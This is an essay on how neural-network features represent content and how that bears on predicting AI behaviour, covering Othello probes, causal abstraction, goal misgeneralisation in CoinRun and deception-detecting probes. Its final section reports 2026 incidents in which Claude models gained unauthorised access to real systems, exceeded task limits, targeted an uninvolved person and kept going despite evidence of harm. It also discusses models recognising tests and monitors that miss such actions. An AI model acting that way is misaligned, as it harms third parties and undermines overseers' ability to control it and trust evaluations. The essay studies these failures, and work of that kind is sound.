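The best-known early experiment on how a network represents the world used Othello, a game two people play with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to continue lists of moves with legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares. The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the activations whether the square was black, white or blank. The probes were two-layer networks, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They were highly accurate, but simpler *linear* probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add up the results, did badly. Li and colleagues could also control the model's moves in certain situations by altering the activations to correspond to a different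 board.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later got good results from a linear probe by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. The probe turned a vector of 512 numbers into three scores for each of the 64 squares, and it worked even on a network with a single layer.

A little algebra shows why the labels could make such a difference. For an occupied square, let u be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when u × p is +1 and white when it is −1. Suppose the activations encode u and p separately. A linear probe for colour must calculate some αu + βp + γ that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases are u = p = 1 and u =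 p = −1, and their values add up to 2γ, so γ must be positive. The values for the two white cases also add up to 2γ, so γ must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a non-linear one can multiply u by p.

Interventions can help us choose between these labels. If a feature represents "my disc", increasing it should have the same effect on the board relative to the player about to move, whether that player is black or white. If it represents "black disc", that relative effect should reverse with every turn. The difference in content between the labels therefore comes with a difference in what the vehicle does.

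Other differences in content would not change the network. The training games in such an experiment can come from a computer program, with no physical discs involved. The same lists of moves could record how two moulds compete for 64 wells in a laboratory tray, if the moulds followed the rules of Othello. A network trained on those records would have the same weights, and the same probes and interventions would work on it.

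### Moving an activation between models

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested whether an activation from one language model could affect another. He trained a separate network to translate a source model's activation vectors into those of a target model, then tested it on 20 new questions. For three pairs of models with the same general design, the translated vector was closest to the target model's own vector for the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, whose target model had a different design, the rate was exactly 5%.

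The harder test was whether a translated vector would affect what the target model wrote. For each of ten questions, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the vector while the target model was processing the prompt "Answer:" and let it write 25 tokens. He did this three times per question, for 30 trials in total. A trial succeeded if the target model's activations for the text it had written were closer to its activations for the original question than to those for any of the other 19 questions. In a control, he inserted the vector for a different question.

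| Source and target | Successes with the right vector | Successes with the wrong vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |

Only the first pair showed an effect. In seven trials the right vector succeeded and the wrong one failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. Correcting for testing three pairs raises this to 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is weaker than that, because the calculation treats the trials as independent. There were only ten different questions, and repeated trials of one question may well succeed or fail together.

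Even in the successful trials, the model typically did not answer the question. It wrote about the area of a triangle after receiving the vector for "What is the square of 9?", and about how many legs animals have after receiving the vector for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that he transferred a vehicle and not its content. He had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it afterwards.

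The distinction is useful, but the experiment does not separate vehicle from content as the two planets do. The models had different weights, and the translator produced a new vector for the target model instead of copying the old one, so differences inside the models are enough to explain why their outputs diverged. Something like the topic also survived, since a question about squaring led to more mathematics and a question about wheels led to more counting. Anyone who thinks a state's content depends on its causal role would expect the content to change when a similar vector has different effects in a different network.

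### Labels as glosses

Egan's view that content is only a gloss offers one response to the puzzle of the twin networks. For a language model, her theory proper would include the weights, the activations and the kinds of text that produce them. The label "water" would be a gloss that helps people keep track of one direction among thousands. We would then not need to explain how the label could have effects on either planet.

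On this view, researchers may say that activity in a given direction makes certain tokens more probable, and that certain texts normally produce this activity. They may use a label as shorthand for both facts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results fit this view well because they suggest that one direction may need two labels, one for what activates it and another for what steering it does. A good test would be to replace the labels in a successful explanation with lists of inputs and effects. If the explanation predicted the outputs just as well, the labels would have been only a convenience.

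Interpretability without labels may even be necessary. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models use some distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers could locate a feature that encodes such a distinction, alter it and measure its effects, and so explain some of the model's behaviour without being able to say what the feature represents. Pierucci and colleagues think the feature might still have a content that people can't express.

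The main difficulty for the gloss view is accounting for mistakes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three ideas of representation: a state may carry information, carry it in a form the system could use, or carry information the system actually uses. They point out that the first idea leaves no room for misrepresentation. Someone wearing glasses that reverse the image will reach to the wrong side, although their visual states carry as much information about the scene as before. If a label merely summarises correlations between a feature and the input, a feature that is active at the wrong time only slightly weakens those correlations.

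One could accept this and treat a network's outputs only as evidence. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss this proposal for a network that picks out photographs of stop signs. We could take its response as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that the response is about stop signs. They reply that the network responds to some complicated property S of images, which most photographs of stop signs in its training data had and most other photographs lacked. Small alterations to an image, such as a few bits of coloured tape, can separate S from stop signs. So to call the network reliable, we need a reason to think that S and stop signs will keep occurring together. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a good theory of this would come very close to a theory of content. But Egan could include the relation between S and stop signs among her facts about the normal environment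 and still deny that it gives the network's states any content.

### Content as causal role

Another answer is that a feature's content depends on its role in the network's computation. The twin networks would then share this content, and changing a feature's role would change what it represents. Content would be relevant to the output, but it would not be broad.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) provides the tools to make this exact. One of its examples is a task that psychologists use with children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. A simple algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they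 don't, and B2 is defined the same way for the faces. The algorithm answers yes when B1 equals B2.

A network L implements an algorithm H, on their account, if changes to the network have the same results as corresponding changes to the algorithm:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. "Run" means letting the altered system finish its calculation, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Researchers can test this with an *interchange intervention*, in which they record activity during one run and insert it into another.

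| Run | Shapes | Faces | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | match | differ | 1 | 0 | no |
| second | differ | match | 0 | 1 | no |
| first, with the activity for B2 from the second | match | differ | 1 | 1 | yes |

Neither ordinary run produces "yes", so a "yes" in the third is good evidence that the researchers have found the activity that carries B2. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units together carry B1. One calculates max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs for the two shapes, and both are zero exactly when the shapes match. In a network trained on the task, researchers could not find the variables in any group of units. They found them only after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a combination of many units.

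This makes it reasonable to say that B2 represents sameness. It carries information about whether the second pair matches, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make it wrong. But Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents. B2 represents that two faces match only because its inputs represent faces. If a duplicate network received the same numbers from pictures of arrows, its B2 would represent that two arrows point the same way. B2's causal role therefore explains why it represents sameness, but something else has to determine whether it represents sameness of faces or of arrow directions.

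A language model's inputs are tokens, and the twin models receive the same ones. Their water features can therefore have the same content if that content is about text, for instance that the word "water" has just occurred. Causal role supports contents of this kind well. It can't establish whether the feature is about H2O, and Geiger and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also decline to commit to the view that causal role is all there is to content.

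A theorem by Sutter and colleagues raises a further problem. If the translation τ can be arbitrarily complicated, any large enough network that solves a task implements *every* algorithm for that task, provided each layer keeps nearly all the information from the layer before. Suppose a network multiplies 12 by 15. One algorithm first works out 12 × 10 and 12 × 5, and another starts with 10 × 15 and 2 × 15. With a contrived enough translation, the network would implement both, and its states would have the intermediate contents of both.

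Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal notion of implementation, but they think some true claims of this sort explain little. If we want to predict behaviour we haven't yet observed, they write, "representations understood purely through their causal role will also not be enough". We also need to know how the system learns, and the parts we pick out should be ones the system itself relies on. Their paper is therefore good support for the claim that causal role contributes to content and makes it testable, but not for the claim that causal role is sufficient.

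On this view, a researcher may explain an answer by saying that the activity recording whether the faces match had the value "match". Transplants between many pairs of inputs would support this explanation, provided the researcher restricted the translation in advance, for example to rotations, and checked it on inputs not used to find it.

### Content from training and surroundings

Cappelen and Dever argue the opposite, that looking for content inside the network is largely a mistake. They imagine a bank's network, SmartCredit, which gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Examining its ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections would not show Lucie why 550 is a statement about her credit. Nobody would examine the molecules in a dollar bill to find out what makes it valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. Similarly, the content of SmartCredit's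 output depends on the network's history and surroundings, such as its training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Externalist theories usually appeal to evolution or to human communities of speakers, so Cappelen and Dever try to remove the details that apply only to people.

This would explain how the twin models can differ in content. But Cappelen and Dever admit that knowing what the score means doesn't tell Lucie why she got it. If a duplicate of SmartCredit had learned from the same numbers in a country where they recorded something else, it would also have produced 550. (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar point about goals, which it suggests need not be completely encoded inside the agent that has them.)

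In Nicholas Shea's theory, content that depends on history explains success at a task. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses the theory to work out what counts as success for a language model. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and its weights are adjusted according to how far the prediction differs from the real token. This reinforces producing probable text. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. Williams argues that this training can give a model the task of answering correctly, because the people prefer answers that are helpful and true.

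He illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that nobody has retrained still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

| Capital of Poland | What the model writes | Is it the probable next word? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Warsaw | yes | yes |
| Kraków, but few people know | Warsaw | yes | no |

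The example changes the world without changing the model, so it separates content from vehicle, which steering cannot do. The output stays the same and is just as successful as a prediction of text, but it is no longer a correct answer. What the model's features represent about Poland does not help to explain why it wrote "Warsaw". But if the model's task is to answer correctly, what they represent can help to explain why it succeeded before the move and failed after it.

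Williams says that human feedback selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, but more exactly it selects against answers that the raters dislike. Raters who thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia would reward the answer "Sydney", just as a faulty gauge would mistrain a flood alarm. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, makes this a general challenge. If human representations of the world, rather than the world itself, drive the training, a network's states may represent only how certain people represent the world. The abstract also questions whether training is the right kind of learning to give a network's states representational functions at all.

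On this account, we may explain that a model reliably names the right capitals because its features carry accurate information about them, and that it fails when its features don't. Records of which signals changed the weights would be relevant evidence. Researchers could also train similar models, some with accurate raters and others with mistaken ones, and compare how well the models' answers match the facts.

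### Correspondences that a network exploits

A model trained only on text has never had any contact with a city, so someone may still doubt that its features could represent cities. Williams's main answer relies on *structural correspondence*, which holds when relations among internal states match relations among external things. Suppose three towns lie along a road at 0, 3 and 4 kilometres, and the activations for their names lie at 1, 7 and 9 along some direction. Each distance between activations is then twice the distance between the corresponding towns, although no activation resembles a town.

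Williams describes studies that found such correspondences in real models. Abdou and colleagues found that prompts mentioning similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which activations followed the order of historical events. However, structural correspondences are easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and this would explain nothing about the frog. Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

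Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence of the required sensitivity. They found that language models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a certain vector to their activations. Adding the same vector in other contexts tended to turn the name of a country into the name of its capital, so that "China" led to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that a model might find the vector by comparing a pair it has already seen:

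$$v(\text{Warsaw}) \approx v(\text{Poland}) + \bigl[v(\text{Paris}) - v(\text{France})\bigr]$$

If so, the relation between two activations affects the output, and not just the activations taken separately.

Showing that success depends on a match with the *world* is harder, because people write about the world and the statistics of their writing have much the same structure. A model's activations might match the relation between countries and capitals only because they match the patterns in which the names occur. Williams therefore looks for cases where the real relation and the patterns in the text differ. Writers may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the patterns in the text, and see which adjustment improves its performance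 more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a model with only pre-training, and more correct answers for one trained on human feedback.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the correct positions. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city was in, while pushing them closer helped a little. Williams argues that, because neither model was trained on human feedback, Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. He also notes that they didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the match between activations and text.

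If a full version of Williams's test favoured the real map, researchers could say that a model answers geography questions well because the arrangement of its activations matches that of the cities. Each step of the test would still alter a vehicle, but the pattern across many alterations would show which external structure the model's success depends on. A single steering intervention cannot show this.

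Twin Earth could share that structure, with different cities in exactly the same arrangement. Its model's activations would then match its cities equally well, and the same disturbance would do the same damage on both planets. The correspondence explains why each model succeeds, but not whether a feature represents Warsaw or its counterpart on Twin Earth. Only the models' different links to the two planets could determine that, and those links don't affect how well either model performs.

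## Predicting AI behaviour outside the training distribution

People who use a trained network mostly want to know what it will do, often in situations unlike any in its *training distribution*, the range and relative frequency of the situations it was trained on. Knowing what its internal states represent may help. For example, if an agent's goal is to find a coin, one would expect it to keep looking for the coin after somebody rearranges the room, but how reliable this prediction is depends on what has changed.

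When a system's surroundings change but its inputs do not, its transition rule makes it behave as before, even if its states now represent something else. When the inputs are new, the system still produces an output for each one, but training does not guarantee that the output will be what the content of its states would lead us to expect.

### A coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) describes an American drinks machine that enters a state, Q, whenever someone inserts an object with the physical properties of a quarter. In the United States, it is natural to say that Q represents a quarter and that the machine makes a mistake when a metal slug produces Q. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa also produces Q, because at the time that coin differed from an American quarter only in the design on its faces.

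| Object | Response | Verdict in the United States | Verdict in Panama, once the owner relies on the machine for local coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| American quarter | accepts | correct | mistake |
| quarter-balboa | accepts | mistake | correct |
| button | rejects | correct | correct |

Dennett thought that no fact about the machine fixes the day on which the verdicts change. The machine's responses stay the same throughout. An engineer who knew which sizes and weights it accepts would predict those responses correctly in both countries, while someone who knew only that it detects American quarters might predict that it would reject quarter-balboas, and would be wrong every time. But the owner can't work out from the engineer's description whether the coins in the box will buy anything in the local shops. She needs to know what usually produces Q where the machine now stands.

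Likewise, if a simulated website returned exactly the characters that the real one would, a language model would take each action with the same probability on both. Whether the website is real can affect the model's behaviour only by changing what the website returns.

### Seeking the coin or moving right

The best-known example of new inputs comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In each program-generated level, the player's character starts at the far left and gets past obstacles to collect a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The paper describes the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". This description includes both an object and a place, and the coin is at the end in every level.

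In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to lead to reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then separated the coin from the end of the level by testing the agent with the coin in a random place that it could reach. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

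Counting coins isn't enough to measure whether an agent pursues the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the experimenters moved it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's net gain was 3.63 percentage points, or about 8% of the 44.50 that the baseline missed, and the paper suggests that it may have come merely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

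"Seeks the coin" and "goes to the end of the level" fit the training data equally well. A theory of content based on history might still choose between them. The reward came from the coin rather than from reaching the end of the level, so on Dretske's view the agent's states should be about the coin, just as the bird's are about foul-tasting monarchs. That is a reasonable account of what the agent's states are for, but it wrongly predicts where the agent will go when the coin is moved. One could say instead that the states represent the end of the level, but the evidence for that comes from the test, not from the training.

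An agent that "goes to the end" might be moving right or heading for any tall wall that faces left. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggested that it was moving right. They also found that the agent's *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned a direction, while its *critic*, which predicts future reward, had learned a location. So there may be no single answer to what the agent represented as its goal.

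### Why the training data did not decide

A small calculation shows how training can leave such a choice open and what settles it in practice. Suppose a toy player has to choose between left and right. One signal, $x_1$, is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. Another, $x_2$, does the same for the end of the level. The correct move y always matches the coin. The player goes right if the following sum is positive:

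$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 (3x_2)$$

The factor of 3 makes the end of the level show up more strongly in the input than the coin does. In training, $x_1 = x_2 = y$, so the sum is $(w_1 + 3w_2)\,y$, and every pair of weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ fits the training data perfectly. With weights (1, 0), the sum depends only on the coin, and with (0, 1/3), it depends only on the end of the level.

Suppose both weights start at zero and each update changes them in proportion to the error times the signal. Then $w_2$ always grows three times as fast as $w_1$, and they stop at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. With the coin on the left and the end on the right, the sum is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the player goes right, away from the coin. The signals' relative strength and the weights' starting point decided this, and neither depends on what earned the reward. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn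 a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real objective, for instance because it involves simpler features.

The remedy is to let the signals disagree during training. If they disagree in even a few examples, only the pair of weights (1, 0) fits every example. In the experiments, randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and randomising more levels helped further. But learning from rare disagreements is slow. If the two signals are equally strong and disagree in a proportion q of examples, the average error in the difference between the weights shrinks at a rate proportional to 2q, and the average error in their sum at a rate proportional to 2 − 2q. When q is 2%, the error in the difference shrinks at a rate 49 times slower than the error in the sum. If training stopped early, the network could therefore have excellent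 scores and still follow the wrong signal.

How much variation an agent needs in training also depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour was no better a guide than shape in the training data, so a researcher would have had as much evidence for labelling the goal "the line" as for labelling it "the yellow thing".

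### Probes and labels on new inputs

Researchers fit a probe or a feature label to one collection of inputs and then rely on it for others, where it can fail. If every deceptive answer in a probe's training set is also a false statement, the probe may learn to detect falsehood. It will then miss people and models that deceive by telling selected truths.

Some probes work well in situations unlike those they were trained on. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on simple examples, such as answers a model wrote when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on the main measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the probe ranks every deceptive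 response above every honest one. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on requests both similar to and different in kind from those in the training set. A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect on both. A probe restricted to about 20 sparse autoencoder features, which had readable labels, could fit the training set and new requests of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse when the kind of request changed. The team reported this as a negative result for sparse autoencoders. A readable label evidently does not guarantee that a feature will keep representing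 the same thing on new kinds of input.

Accidental matches are more likely in larger models. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and a property grows with the size of the model. Suppose a model has a million features, each of which is on or off at random for each of 20 texts. The chance that a given feature matches a given labelling of the texts is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so on average about one feature will match the labelling perfectly. With 40 texts, the chance that any of the million features matches perfectly falls to about one in a million.

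Testing the probe on new texts of the same kind will expose a coincidence like this, but not a correlation that holds throughout the training distribution, such as the one between the coin and the end of the level. High accuracy on held-out data therefore rules out luck, but it doesn't show which of two correlated properties the probe has found.

### Models that treated real systems as simulations

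In 2026, several language models received inputs that their training had not prepared them for. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

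The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, including working public websites, genuine security certificates and checks designed to keep out automated visitors. Yet one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing all this in its written reasoning as an elaborate simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet at only about 1% of its steps. Mythos 5 could usually recognise the evidence in isolation, but rarely did so in the middle of a long task.

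In July, Anthropic said roughly that Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed its targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, concluding that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed. If the explanation is right, the model should stop when it gets better evidence. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the original record with the evidence altered. At one point, signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model's reasoning allowed that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

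The model did respond to the difference between real and simulated targets, but only when the latest input was unambiguous. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way of doing the same thing. This counts against saving the explanation by supposing that the model thought the systems were real and didn't care.

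A related incident was less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately allowed internet access in its own security exercise. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, although the model had targeted an uninvolved person.

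*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of this case. Models on long tasks periodically replace the record of their earlier work with a summary. The researchers added to that summary as many as 16 hints or explicit statements that the person was real and uninvolved. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the limits of the task. When it resumed the task without being asked, it continued in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to continue stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

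The two sets of results may differ because Anthropic's line was in the output that the model had just received, whereas AISI's additions were in a summary of earlier work. In some replays, Anthropic also reminded Mythos 5 which systems its task covered. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one step since, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A description such as "continues what it is doing unless the latest input clearly forbids it" predicts these results better than any statement about whether the model believed in the simulation.

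With another model, Claude Opus 4.7, changing the inputs showed which of two attributions mattered. Its reasoning acknowledged that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran the model after adding different pieces of information:

| Added information | Reruns in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| none | about 69% |
| a record showing that the business had existed for years | about 67% |
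| a notice on the system that access was not permitted | about 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

"It thinks the target is real" and "It thinks it has permission" both fitted the original record, and only altering the inputs distinguished them. The second attribution was much more useful for predicting when the model would stop. The first was useless for this, although it was true according to the model's own output.

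Many of the models' training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may incline the models to conclude that they are in one. If so, the case resembles CoinRun, because an agent that spares real systems and an agent that merely finishes its task can behave identically as long as neither can reach a real system.

Attempts to read the model's internal states did not settle what it believed. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. The model's stated reasoning was no more reliable as a guide. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident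 when given the reasoning, and about 50% when given only the actions and their results.

### What to base a prediction on

Attributing content to a system on the basis of its training requires no access to its internals. The attribution is short, covers indefinitely many situations, and gives a standard for mistakes, so we can say that the CoinRun agent failed when it ran past the coin. Defenders of historical theories can fairly say that such attributions were always meant for this purpose and not as forecasts. But people do use them as forecasts, and when several properties coincided in training, the attribution may name one while the system follows another. Forecasts are most reliable when those properties occurred separately in some training examples. If the coin's position had varied in some of the training levels, someone who knew this would have had good reason to expect the agent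 to look for the coin.

A description of internal dispositions avoids this risk, at least in principle. It correctly predicts what the coin detector will do in Panama, and engineers who have a network's weights can find out how it will respond to a new input by running it, provided they have the input. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and each reply from the outside world affected what came next. Predicting the whole sequence would require predicting the internet's replies as well as the model's behaviour. A short summary such as "moves right" is easier to use, but it too is a generalisation from observed cases and can fail in new ones.

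Dispositions may also be matters of probability. A third model in Anthropic's study, an internal research model, stopped of its own accord when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If twenty such stretches were independent of one another, the chance that it would stop in at least one of them would be

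$$1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68$$

If the same factor made it continue each time, the chance would stay close to 5.5%. Anthropic did not know which case was closer to the truth. We also can't tell from a description of dispositions, however complete, whether an action will do any harm, because that depends on whether the system it acts on is real.

Testing an attribution on shifted inputs can produce a claim that is both short enough to remember and supported by evidence from those inputs. The tests on Opus 4.7, for example, supported the claim that the model stops when it learns it has no permission. But every test leaves some rival explanation untested. Moving the coin could not show whether the agent was moving right or heading for a wall. Passing many tests also does not rule out failures. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests, and this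 figure applies only to situations like those in the tests.

Different tests of the same models can give very different figures. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In 100 similar simulated scenarios run by Järviniemi and colleagues, the same two models attempted the final step of an attack in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The measures differ because Anthropic also counted lesser steps, such as faking an identity. Both teams also used an automated auditor whose details affect the results. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, at 82% in Anthropic's and 60% in the other. The tests were therefore better for identifying the worst model than for estimating how often any of them would misbehave.

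Models with equal scores can also have different dispositions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 0% in the AISI scenarios, but GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mostly about an attack being harmful or outside the task. If the reasoning is a good guide, the two models would behave differently when attacking was easy.

Prediction is harder when a model can recognise that it is being tested. The descriptions "avoids harm" and "avoids harm when being tested" lead to the same predictions for every test the model recognises. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but their output was also much more likely to mention that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. The researchers could not determine how much of the improvement was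 genuine. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning correctly identified the results it was getting as fabricated, so it is hard to know what it would have done with real ones.

More tests of the same sort won't separate these possibilities. Researchers would need test inputs that the model cannot distinguish from those of ordinary use. The coin detector is a reason for optimism about such tests, because if the inputs match those in real use exactly, the model's behaviour has to match too, whether or not anything it is dealing with is real. Replaying records of real use comes close to this, but only until the model does something it did not do the first time. After that, researchers have to make up how the environment responds.
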